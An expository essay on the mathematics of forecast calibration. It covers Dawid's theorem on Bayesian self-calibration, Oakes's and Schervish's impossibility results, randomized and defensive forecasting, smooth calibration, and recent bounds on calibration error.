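A selection rule picks the days on which we check the forecasts. Whether it includes day $k$ may depend only on the outcomes before day $k$ and the forecast for day $k$. It may select every day, the even-numbered days, the days after a rainy day, or the days with forecasts above 90 percent. It may not select the rainy days, because then almost any forecaster would seem to underestimate the chance of rain.

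Let $e_j$ be the discrepancy on the $j$th selected day. The forecaster is calibrated on a sequence with respect to the rule if

$$\frac{e_1+e_2+\cdots+e_m}{m}\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty,$$

or if the rule selects only finitely many days. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), gives this definition and two standards based on it. A forecaster is computably calibrated if it is calibrated with respect to every computable selection rule. It is high-low calibrated if it is calibrated on the days with forecasts of at least one half, and also on the days with forecasts below one half. The high-low test is so weak that nearly any useful notion of calibration implies it.

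Passing a calibration test does not make a forecaster accurate. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give the example of weather that alternates between rain on odd days and no rain on even days. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated if we group the days by forecast, and so is one who says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days. A rule that selects only the odd days distinguishes the two, because it rains on all of those days while the first forecaster still says 50 percent.

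With enough selection rules, calibration nearly determines the forecasts. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts meeting his criterion must eventually agree. Suppose two computable forecasters are both computably calibrated on the same sequence, but one's forecast exceeds the other's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program can select days with a gap of about that size. The frequency of rain on those days would have to match both average forecasts, which is impossible because the averages differ.

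Calibration also matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose someone leaves their umbrella at home whenever the forecast chance of rain is 30 percent, but it rains on 80 percent of those days. They would have done better to treat "30 percent" as "80 percent". *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a suitable measure of miscalibration equals the average loss that such a person could have avoided by changing their response to each forecast.

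### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what forecasters should believe about their own calibration. He considered a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. This forecaster has a prior over all possible sequences of events, and each forecast is the prior's probability of rain given everything observed so far.

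Dawid's theorem covers any rule that selects days using only information available the day before. Whatever the prior, a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated on the days the rule selects.

The proof depends on the fact that the forecaster always expects the next discrepancy to average zero, since the forecast is the forecaster's own probability of rain. Consider the running total

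$$S_m=e_1+\frac{e_2}{2}+\frac{e_3}{3}+\cdots+\frac{e_m}{m}.$$

Each discrepancy has a variance of at most 1/4 and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variance of $S_m$ is therefore at most $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots)=\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41, for every $m$. By a standard theorem, a running total with zero expected change and bounded variance converges with probability 1. Whenever $S_m$ converges, the ordinary average of the discrepancies tends to zero.

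Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. Under the forecaster's prior, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, so the probability that the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 or more of the first 100 days is below one in a billion. If this happens, a coherent forecaster can only treat it as bad luck. The prior may already allow for learning from past errors, but the forecaster cannot add a correction from outside the prior.

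A forecaster may notice that it rained on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. The next forecast of 30 percent already takes the whole record into account, so changing it to 20 percent would mean giving the same event two probabilities on the same information.

Dawid also thought it unreasonable to give probability zero to being miscalibrated, since real forecasters are miscalibrated all the time. The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every possible sequence, because certainty about calibration would then be justified. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a prior existed.

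### Oakes's answer and Dawid's comment

Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. His proof uses a function $f$ that maps each number between 0 and 1 to a different number in that range. Suppose that whenever the forecast is $x$, the true probability of rain is $f(x)$. Then, among the days on which the forecaster announces exactly $x$, the frequency of rain approaches $f(x)$, which never equals $x$.

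Any function that never returns its own argument will do. One example is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } x<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] x-\tfrac12 & \text{if } x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The true probability of rain is 80 percent if the forecast is 30 percent, and 20 percent if the forecast is 70 percent. If the true probability never equals the forecast, it must jump somewhere as the forecast varies, because a continuous function from the range 0 to 100 percent to itself always has a point where its output equals its input.

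Oakes's argument compares days with exactly the same forecast, so it does not apply directly to a forecaster who never announces the same number twice. With the function above, however, that forecaster also fails the high-low test. The function makes every forecast below one half too low by one half, and every other forecast too high by the same amount. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and its average discrepancy converges to $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with probability 1. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster's prior gives this result probability zero.

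Dawid published a comment directly after Oakes's paper, titled *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, which V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, cites as a different proof. The deterministic version of the argument makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half:

$$x_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_k<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } p_k\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

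This is the diagonal construction applied to probabilities. It rains on every day when the forecast is below one half, so each discrepancy in that group is greater than $\tfrac12$. It stays dry on every other day, so each discrepancy in that group is at most $-\tfrac12$. Since at least one group is infinite, the forecaster fails the high-low test.

Hedging by always forecasting 50 percent does not help, because then it never rains. If the forecaster responds to the dry weather by lowering the forecast to 49 percent, it rains the next day. This argument requires the weather to depend on the announced forecast. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains how choosing the forecast at random can avoid the result.

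### Laplace's rule against this weather

Laplace's rule is an example of a reasonable forecaster that can appear to succeed overall and still fail. It sets the probability of rain to (rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). Dawid (1982) derives the rule by assuming that it rains each day independently with the same unknown probability, and that all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand.

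| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3/7 | 1 | 4/7 |

On every odd day the forecast is 1/2 and it stays dry. On every even day $2j$ the forecast is $j/(2j+1)$, slightly below 1/2, and it rains.

After 1,000 days, the average forecast was 49.8 percent, close to the 50 percent of days on which it rained. But it rained on none of the 500 days with a forecast of at least 50 percent and on all of the other 500, when the average forecast was 49.7 percent. The forecasts therefore fail both parts of the high-low test by about 50 percentage points.

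One objection to this test is that it treats forecasts of 49.9 percent and 50 percent as very different. Perchet's *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) notes that forecasts approaching one half from both sides can look calibrated if we group together all those close to one half. Laplace's rule also passes that test here. Dawid observed in 1982 that whenever the frequency of rain converges, the rule's forecasts converge to the same number, so a group of forecasts around that number eventually includes every day.

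In this example, however, the failure does not depend on a sharp boundary. Dawid suggested checking Laplace's rule on the days that follow a rainy day. In the alternating weather, those days are all dry, but the forecast for each is 50 percent.

### What computability adds

The proof applies to any function that assigns a probability to every finite record of outcomes, whether or not a program can compute it. Even the universal mixture over all computable measures has a sequence that defeats it. In the earlier results, an incomputable predictor could succeed because it only had to predict computable sequences. Here the forecaster has to be calibrated on every sequence, so being incomputable does not help.

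The universal mixture is calibrated on every computable sequence. The probability it assigns to the correct next bit converges to 1, so its discrepancies tend to zero whichever days we select. A computable forecaster cannot be calibrated on every computable sequence, because the sequence that defeats it is also computable.

The program that generates that sequence may be unable to compare the forecasts exactly with one half, so it again allows a small error. It calculates each forecast to within 0.01 and makes it rain only if the calculated value is below one half. We then check the forecaster separately on the days with calculated values below one half and on the remaining days. Computable selection rules can pick out these two groups, since the forecasts depend only on past outcomes. It rains on every day in the first group, although the exact forecasts there are below 0.51, and it never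 rains in the second group, although the exact forecasts there are at least 0.49. So the forecaster is not computably calibrated on this sequence.

### How common are the bad sequences?

Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster fails the high-low test on uncountably many sequences. One way to see this is to let the weather be anything on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, and to set it on the remaining days by the rule that defeats the forecaster. There are uncountably many ways to fill in the free days. One of the two groups contains at least half of the first $n$ days for infinitely many $n$. Very few of the first $n$ days are free, so the average discrepancy in that group keeps returning to about one half or more in size.

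Schervish also proved that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecaster. We can construct one in the same way as the incomputable sequence that defeats every total predictor, except that each time a forecaster's turn comes, we oppose it for much longer than all the preceding days combined. This makes the forecaster badly miscalibrated by the end of each of its turns. Schervish concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability" (quoted by Belot).

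Dawid replied that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster are still rare in an important sense, because every computable prior gives the set of them probability zero. This follows from his 1982 theorem. A computable prior produces a computable forecaster and gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which that forecaster fails. That set includes every sequence that defeats all computable forecasters.

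Dawid's reply does not cover the sequences that defeat one particular forecaster, because another computable prior may give them probability 1. For instance, a prior that puts all its probability on 010101... gives probability 1 to the failure of Laplace's rule.

A program that reads random coin tosses can still produce an infinite sequence that defeats every forecaster in a broad computable class, including randomized ones. V'yugin's *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes such a program, which succeeds with probability as close to 1 as we like. For each forecaster in the class, some computable selection rule reveals an average error of at least 1/16. This is consistent with Dawid's reply because the program may stop before it has produced an infinite sequence, and the probabilities of its outputs do not form a computable measure. A computable prior can therefore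 give probability zero to a kind of sequence that a program using coin tosses produces with probability close to 1.

Belot compares successes and failures without using a prior. He proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster is high-low calibrated form a meagre set, which means a topologically negligible one. The proof uses the Banach-Mazur game with the same kind of strategy as his result on beating chance, but this game covers all infinite sequences and a program need not choose the moves. On each turn, Player 2 opposes the forecaster until one group has an average discrepancy of at least one quarter in absolute value, which is possible after any finite record.

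There are only countably many computable forecasters, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre. So the set of sequences on which at least one computable forecaster is high-low calibrated is also meagre. In this topological sense, no computable forecaster is high-low calibrated on a typical sequence.

### Is the Bayesian's confidence irrational?

Schervish's result is the weakest evidence against the Bayesian's confidence, because an uncountable set of failures can still be negligible. Belot's example is the Cantor set, the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base three without the digit 1. It is uncountable, but it has total length zero and is meagre. The set of successes can also be uncountable. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is high-low calibrated on every sequence in which half the days are rainy in the long run, and there are uncountably many such sequences.

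The Bayesian's confidence comes from the Bayesian's own prior, so the theorem gives nobody else a reason to trust the forecasts. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's 1982 paper, gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd days and no even ones. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

Kadane nevertheless did not find the Bayesian's certainty unreasonable. The prior already specifies how the forecaster will respond to every possible record, so if the forecaster expected to be too low on some recognisable group of days, the forecasts for those days would already be higher. He also pointed out that nobody could write down such a prior, because it would have to account for every future observation and every new meteorological theory. A real forecaster can therefore doubt whether the stated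 prior is adequate, even though the prior itself does not allow for that doubt. Lad (1984), in *The Calibration Question*, similarly suggests that people should weigh the possibility of bad luck against that of inadequate knowledge.

Belot thinks the topological result makes the problem worse. In some problems of estimating unknown probabilities, typical priors fail to find the right answer in typical cases, but other priors always succeed, so we can blame the failure on the choice of prior. For calibration, no better prior exists. Those who hold that rationality requires a prior and Bayesian updating must therefore say that rationality requires being certain of success at a task where success is topologically rare.

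This criticism assumes that topological rarity is a reason for doubt, but a topologically small, or meagre, set can still be highly probable. The set of sequences with half 1s in the long run is meagre, yet anyone tossing a fair coin should expect to get one of them. Belot's theorem shows that no finite record can rule out future miscalibration, but not that miscalibration is likely, so it cannot by itself make the Bayesian's confidence irrational.

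Under the principle that Dennis Lindley named "Cromwell's rule", no possible event should have probability zero. With infinite sequences some exceptions are unavoidable, just as a dart has probability zero of hitting any exact point on a board. Dawid therefore required positive probability only for events we are not prepared to ignore. He thought miscalibration was such an event, and said that the resulting conflict with coherence had shaken his confidence that coherence was always the right standard.

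Dawid's proof assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. He believed that dropping this assumption would not change the general conclusion. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) further examines how the assumption relates to Bayesian convergence.

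Belot accepts that statisticians who use Bayesian methods for practical purposes need not worry about any of this. Calibration concerns an infinite future, and a prior can give a long run of bad forecasts a small but positive probability. In 1982 Dawid advised choosing a test in advance and doubting the prior if it had given the result an extremely low probability. He developed this view in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), which treats probabilistic theories as claims that observations can refute.

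A forecaster who follows this advice gives up coherence, because the revision does not follow from the prior. Dawid acknowledged that revising the prior might not improve calibration either. If a fixed rule determines when and how to revise the prior, the whole procedure is another deterministic forecaster, so it too is miscalibrated on some sequence.

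## Do random forecasts or continuous tests escape the calibration result?

Both escape it, but each involves a trade-off. Any deterministic forecaster fails if it rains exactly when its forecast is below 50 percent. This failure requires weather that depends on the announced forecast and a test that treats a forecast of 49.99 percent differently from one of 50 percent. Random forecasts remove the first condition if nobody who controls the weather sees the announced forecast in time. Continuous tests remove the second because they treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

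We can imagine a rainmaker who knows the forecaster's method and chooses the weather to try to make the forecasts look bad.

### Drawing the forecast at random

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated against any rainmaker. On a given day, such a forecaster might announce 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3. The rainmaker may know these probabilities and remember all the past weather and forecasts, but must choose the day's weather without seeing which forecast is drawn.

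*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses a score that groups the days by forecast, squares the difference between the forecast and the frequency of rain in each group, and averages these squares over all days. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that their forecaster's score is below $\varepsilon$ eventually exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the original paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

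Hart found a short proof in 1995. It uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which concerns games between two players who each have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. The theorem implies that if, for every strategy of the first player, the second has a reply that achieves a certain average result, then the second has a single strategy that achieves this result against all of them.

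The order can be reversed here because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Reversing it is usually a mistake. For example, every computable sequence has a total predictor that learns it, but no single total predictor learns them all.

It is therefore enough to find a good reply to a rainmaker whose strategy the forecaster knows. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of $N$ values spaced $1/N$ apart. Two kinds of error remain after $T$ days:

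- Rounding changes each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$.
- Chance makes the number of rainy days in a group of $n$ days differ from its expected value by about $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ at most. If $N$ groups share the $T$ days equally, these differences add up to $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$, or $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ per day. Unequal groups give a smaller total.

With $N=10$ and 1,000 days, each kind of error is at most 5 percentage points, so the expected gap between forecast and frequency is at most 10 points. In general, $N^3$ days are enough to keep the expected gap to at most $1/N$. By the minimax theorem, some random strategy does equally well without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

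The proof does not construct this strategy, and searching for it directly would be hopeless. With 11 possible forecasts and ten days, there are $11^{1023}$ deterministic rules to mix, even if the rules depend only on past weather.

### A method that uses two neighbouring forecasts

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* gives a method that a person could carry out by hand. For each possible forecast, the forecaster keeps a running total of the outcome minus the forecast. A positive total means it has rained more often than forecast on the days with that forecast.

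If some forecast has a total of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the total must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring forecasts, because it is never negative for 0 percent and never positive for 100 percent. The forecaster chooses between these two forecasts at random, with probabilities that make their totals cancel on average.

Suppose the total is 20 for forecasts of 40 percent and −10 for forecasts of 50 percent. The method announces 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3, since $\tfrac13\cdot20-\tfrac23\cdot10=0$. The aim is to keep the sum of the squared totals from growing quickly. With these probabilities, the sum grows by about 1.6 on average, whether or not it rains. If the forecaster always announced 40 percent here, the rainmaker could add about 24.4 to the sum by making it rain, and if the forecaster always announced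 50 percent, a dry day would add about 10.3.

The remaining growth comes mostly from the distance between the two forecasts, so a finer grid reduces it. A slight variant of the method has a long-run error of at most half the grid spacing. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* calls this approach "backcasting" because the forecaster corrects the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow.

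### What randomness cannot do

Choosing forecasts at random doesn't help if the rainmaker sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The rainmaker can then make it rain exactly when the number drawn is below 50 percent, and the forecasts fail as badly as deterministic ones. Belot points out that the rainmaker in the original argument responds only to the announced number, so how the forecaster chose it doesn't matter.

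Even when the number stays hidden, a forecaster who uses a fixed grid cannot eliminate the error. Suppose all forecasts are whole percentages. The rainmaker keeps the day dry if the forecast is more likely than not to be at least 50 percent, and otherwise makes it rain. The forecaster's best response is to announce 49 and 50 percent with equal probability. It then rains, and the forecast is off by 51 percentage points if it was 49 percent and by 50 points if it was 50 percent.

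Suppose we add up the discrepancies separately for forecasts below 50 percent and for the rest. The difference between the two totals grows by at least 0.005 a day on average. After $n$ days, one total should therefore be at least about $0.0025n$ in size, so the forecasts in that group are off by at least a quarter of a percentage point on average. V'yugin's game-theoretic version of Oakes's example establishes a limit of this kind for random forecasts of fixed precision. The forecaster has to keep refining the grid to make the error vanish.

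### Public predictions that remain true

Hiding the forecast is reasonable for weather, which forecasts don't affect, but less reasonable for a public prediction about an election or a price, because people may hear the prediction and change what they do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that such a prediction could still be correct, provided that the outcome responds continuously to it.

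Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ of a traffic jam persuades some drivers to stay at home, so that the true probability becomes $0.9-0.6p$. Announcing 90 percent would reduce the true probability to 36 percent, so the forecast would be wrong. But announcing 56.25 percent makes the true probability exactly 56.25 percent. This forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after drivers react to it.

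A reaction with a jump, such as the one in Oakes's proof, may have no fixed point, but a continuous reaction always has one.

To find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know how people will react. Defensive forecasting relies on the same mathematical fact but does not require this knowledge. Instead, the test of the forecasts has to be continuous, and the world may react in any way.

### Defensive forecasting

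Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, test forecasts by imagining a sceptic who bets against them. Before the forecast, the sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ that the forecaster might choose. The forecaster then announces $p$, and the weather $x$ is 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. The sceptic's gain is

$$S(p)\,(x-p).$$

A positive stake is a bet on rain, and a negative one is a bet against it. Either bet would be fair if $p$ were the true probability, so a sceptic who makes a large profit has good evidence against the forecasts.

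If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always choose $p$ so that the sceptic gains nothing, whatever the weather:

- If $S(p)=0$ for some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$, and there is no bet.
- If $S$ is never zero, continuity means that it has the same sign everywhere. If it is always positive, the forecaster announces 1. The gain is then $S(1)(x-1)$, which is zero if it rains and negative otherwise.
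- If $S$ is always negative, the forecaster announces 0. The gain is $S(0)\,x$, which is zero if it stays dry and negative otherwise.

If the forecaster repeats this every day, the sceptic's capital never rises. The forecaster needs to know the sceptic's stakes but nothing about the weather, which may even depend on $p$.

The lemma can fail if the sceptic's stake jumps at a threshold. Suppose the sceptic stakes 1 on rain when the forecast is below 50 percent and 1 against rain otherwise, so that the stake jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, the sceptic gains at least one half every day. If the stake instead falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 49 percent to −1 at 51 percent, it is zero at 50 percent, and the forecaster can safely announce 50 percent.

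*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the continuous method to Leonid Levin, whose work on semimeasures also made Solomonoff's predictor rigorous. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura extended the lemma in 2004 to a much wider range of outcomes than rain and no rain.

### From the lemma to calibration

To obtain calibrated forecasts, we need a sceptic who bets that past errors will continue. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with the simplest case. Let $D_t$ be the sum of all the discrepancies through day $t$. Then

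$$D_t^2=D_{t-1}^2+2D_{t-1}(x_t-p_t)+(x_t-p_t)^2.$$

The middle term is twice the gain of a sceptic who stakes $D_{t-1}$, so the forecaster can keep it at or below zero. The last term is at most 1. After $T$ days, $D_T^2$ is therefore at most $T$, and the average discrepancy is at most $1/\sqrt T$ in size.

If the first forecast is 0, the method then predicts with complete certainty that each day's weather will match the previous day's. When rainy and dry days alternate, it is wrong every day after the first dry day. Yet its average forecast over $T$ days is within $1/T$ of the frequency of rain, because the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes differ only by the last day's weather.

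A better sceptic considers how the forecaster has done with similar forecasts. Let $K(p,p_s)$ be 1 when $p=p_s$ and fall smoothly toward zero as the two move apart. The sceptic stakes

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K(p,p_s)\,(x_s-p_s).$$

If it has rained more often than forecast after forecasts near 30 percent, the stake near 30 percent is positive. The forecaster then chooses either a point where the past errors balance or one of the endpoints, 0 or 100 percent. The argument with squares then applies to the errors around every forecast at once.

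We can try this method on weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Suppose the first forecast is 50 percent and $K$ is narrow. The first day is dry, which makes the stake negative everywhere, so the next forecast is 0 and it rains. The forecast that balances these two errors is about 25 percent, and it rains again. The next forecasts are about 38, 44 and 47 percent, with rain each time. Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts must approach 50 percent in this weather.

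They also ran a version of the method on artificial data. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the frequency of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the method's forecasts moved away from 50 percent fairly quickly once the zeros began. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that a method designed only to satisfy a sceptic can also follow a changing frequency.

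### What smooth tests no longer detect

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can satisfy a weakened form of calibration. Foster and Sergiu Hart developed a similar notion, smooth calibration, in 2018, and *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* later defined continuous calibration, which covers both. These weaker forms divide each day among several overlapping groups, in proportions that change gradually with the forecast. Days with forecasts of 69.9 and 70 percent then go into nearly the same groups, whereas the classical definition separates them entirely.

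Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define the smooth calibration error after $T$ days as the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)$$

over all functions $f$ with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than the forecast does. Between forecasts of 49.5 and 50.5 percent, for example, $f$ can change by at most 0.01. The high-low test requires a much sharper change, so it is not among these tests.

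Deterministic forecasts can pass all the smooth tests in the long run even if the rainmaker sees each forecast in advance. This is their main advantage over random forecasts, which are guaranteed to work only if the rainmaker can't see them in advance. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the deterministic forecaster only has to find a zero of a function on a line, which is easy. With many possible outcomes, it has to find a fixed point in a space of many dimensions, and computer scientists believe such points can be very hard to compute. Random forecasts require only the solution to a finite game, which standard methods can find efficiently relative to the size of the game.

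But smooth tests miss patterns that depend on tiny differences between forecasts. In the threshold weather, the forecasts gather around 50 percent and it rains on about half the days, so the record looks good. Yet anyone who can read enough decimal places of the forecast knows each day's weather, because it rains after 49.9999 percent and stays dry after 50.0001 percent.

With these forecasts, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is given as at least 50 percent will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one. Always taking it would be right about half the time. Foster and Hart point out that people who are nearly indifferent between two actions could choose between them at random, with probabilities that change gradually around the cutoff. Someone who did this here would also be right about half the time, as a forecast near 50 percent suggests.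 Smooth calibration therefore suits people whose responses change gradually, but it can badly mislead those who use a sharp cutoff.

### How quickly the errors can shrink

The classical calibration error is found by totaling the discrepancies for each distinct forecast, then summing the absolute values of these totals. Hart's proof gives an average error of $1/N$ after $N^3$ days, which is a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ days. For more than two decades, nobody could guarantee a smaller power of $T$.

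Dagan and colleagues improved on the $T^{2/3}$ bound in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), though they did not say by how much. They studied a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other removes any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in it. The second player tries to leave as few signs as possible.

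The signs represent errors that the forecaster has yet to correct. A plus means that it has rained too often on days with a given forecast, such as 70 percent. The forecaster can reduce this error, on average, by announcing 70 percent on a later day when the true probability is lower, such as 60 percent. A minus means that it has rained too rarely, and reducing that error requires a day when the true probability is higher than the forecast. A player's method for leaving few signs on the board therefore gives a forecasting method with a small calibration error.

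Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for this game that gives the first explicit improvement, a bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500. Their proof uses the minimax theorem and does not give an efficient forecaster. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an efficient forecaster that improves on $T^{2/3}$ by an unspecified amount and takes about $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps. Although this is efficient in theory, a million days would require more than $10^{21}$ steps, again ignoring constants.

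Fair coin tosses force an error of at least order $\sqrt T$ on any forecaster. Qiao and Valiant (2020) were the first to prove a larger lower bound, of order $T^{0.528}$, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to $T^{0.54389}$. The best possible exponent is therefore between about 0.544 and 0.663.

### Distance to calibration

The classical error can exaggerate small faults. Suppose it rains on exactly 500,000 of a million days and every forecast is 50 percent, so the error is zero. If we change each forecast by a different amount smaller than one millionth, every day becomes its own group and the error rises to about 500,000.

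*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures how far the forecasts are from a perfectly calibrated set. For daily forecasts, this distance is the smallest total change that would make them perfectly calibrated on the weather that occurred. In the example, it is less than 1. Qiao and Zheng proved in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to order $\sqrt T$, but their method required solving an enormous game.

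Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, replaced it with a deterministic method that takes a few lines to describe. The allowed forecasts are $0, 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$. The forecaster keeps an imaginary record, which may differ slightly from the forecasts actually announced:

1. Find two neighbouring forecasts such that the total discrepancy in the imaginary record is zero or positive for the lower one and zero or negative for the higher one.
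2. Announce either of them.
3. After seeing the weather, enter the higher forecast in the imaginary record if it rained and the lower one if it did not.

Each entry moves a total toward zero, possibly past it, by at most 1. If it rains, for example, the new discrepancy is positive and is assigned to the higher forecast, whose total was zero or negative. No total in the imaginary record therefore exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the record's classical error is at most $m+1$. Replacing each forecast in that record with the frequency of rain in its group makes the record perfectly calibrated, and the total change in the forecasts equals the classical error.

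The announced forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most $1/m$ a day, or $T/m$ altogether, so the announced forecasts' distance to calibration is at most $T/m+m+1$. Choosing $m=\sqrt T$ gives $2\sqrt T+1$. Over a million days, changing the forecasts by an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated. The bound holds even if the rainmaker sees every forecast.

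It was harder to show that no forecaster can do much better. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster who knows that the weather is a fair coin toss can correct past errors with slightly biased forecasts. Qiao and Zheng showed that the distance then grows no faster than $(\log T)^{3/2}$. They used a different rainmaker to prove a lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$, which left a gap between $T^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt T$.

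Ji and Gu closed this gap with a rainmaker who forces the forecaster to make new errors when correcting old ones. If it has rained more often than the forecasts implied, the rainmaker raises the probability of rain above one half, and the forecaster has to announce an even higher probability to correct the past error. If it has rained less often, the rainmaker lowers the probability below one half, and the forecaster has to announce an even lower one. The forecasts above 50 percent are then too high and those below it too low, which a smooth test can detect. If the forecaster makes no such corrections, the total discrepancy tends to drift until it reaches $\sqrt T/3$ in size. The rainmaker then repeats the same weather every day, so the discrepancy can never shrink. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$, which implies a distance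 of at least half that.

| Measure after $T$ days | Best proven lower limit | Best guarantee | Deterministic forecaster possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical calibration error | order $T^{0.54389}$ | order $T^{0.662942288}$ | No |
| Distance to calibration | order $\sqrt T$ | $2\sqrt T+1$ | Yes |

### Patterns that a calibrated forecaster can miss

A forecaster can meet these guarantees without knowing anything about the weather. If dry and rainy days alternate, a constant forecast of 50 percent fails when we check the odd days separately. Foster and Vohra point out that this check is not always enough. If two dry days are followed by two rainy days, over and over, the constant forecast is calibrated on both the odd and the even days, even though it always rains after two dry days.

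Adding a selection rule for the days after two dry days would expose the failure. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable collection of such rules, some random forecaster is calibrated under all of them on every sequence. The computable rules are countable, so some random forecaster is calibrated under every computable rule, but no program can be that forecaster.

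If a program chooses its forecasts at random, the rainmaker does not know each day's forecast, but a second program can still calculate the average forecast for that day over all possible random draws. The argument against computable deterministic forecasters then works with these averages in place of the forecasts.

Tests other than calibration have a similar weakness. Suppose a test must pass or fail the forecaster after a fixed number of days, and gives anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95 percent chance of passing. Sandroni proved that someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever happens. The proof again uses a minimax argument. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could achieve this chance by announcing the true probabilities, so some random strategy achieves it against every rainmaker.

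This ignorant forecaster may need far more computing power than the test. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a fast test that reads the first part of the data as a large number and the rest as a list of its factors. If the correct factors appear, the test fails any forecaster who did not give them a high probability. To pass without knowing the source of the data, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

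Comparing forecasters is often more informative than testing one alone. On alternating weather, a forecaster who says 90 percent before each rainy day and 10 percent before each dry day is not calibrated, but is much more useful than one who always says 50 percent. *Calibeating* gives a method that takes another person's forecasts and produces new ones whose average squared error is lower by roughly the first forecaster's calibration error, also measured in squares. The new forecasts can also be calibrated. In this example, the first forecaster's average squared error and calibration error are both 0.01, so the new forecasts approach certainty about the correct weather, but only because the first forecaster had already found the pattern.

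## What happens when the world contains the predictor or others like it?

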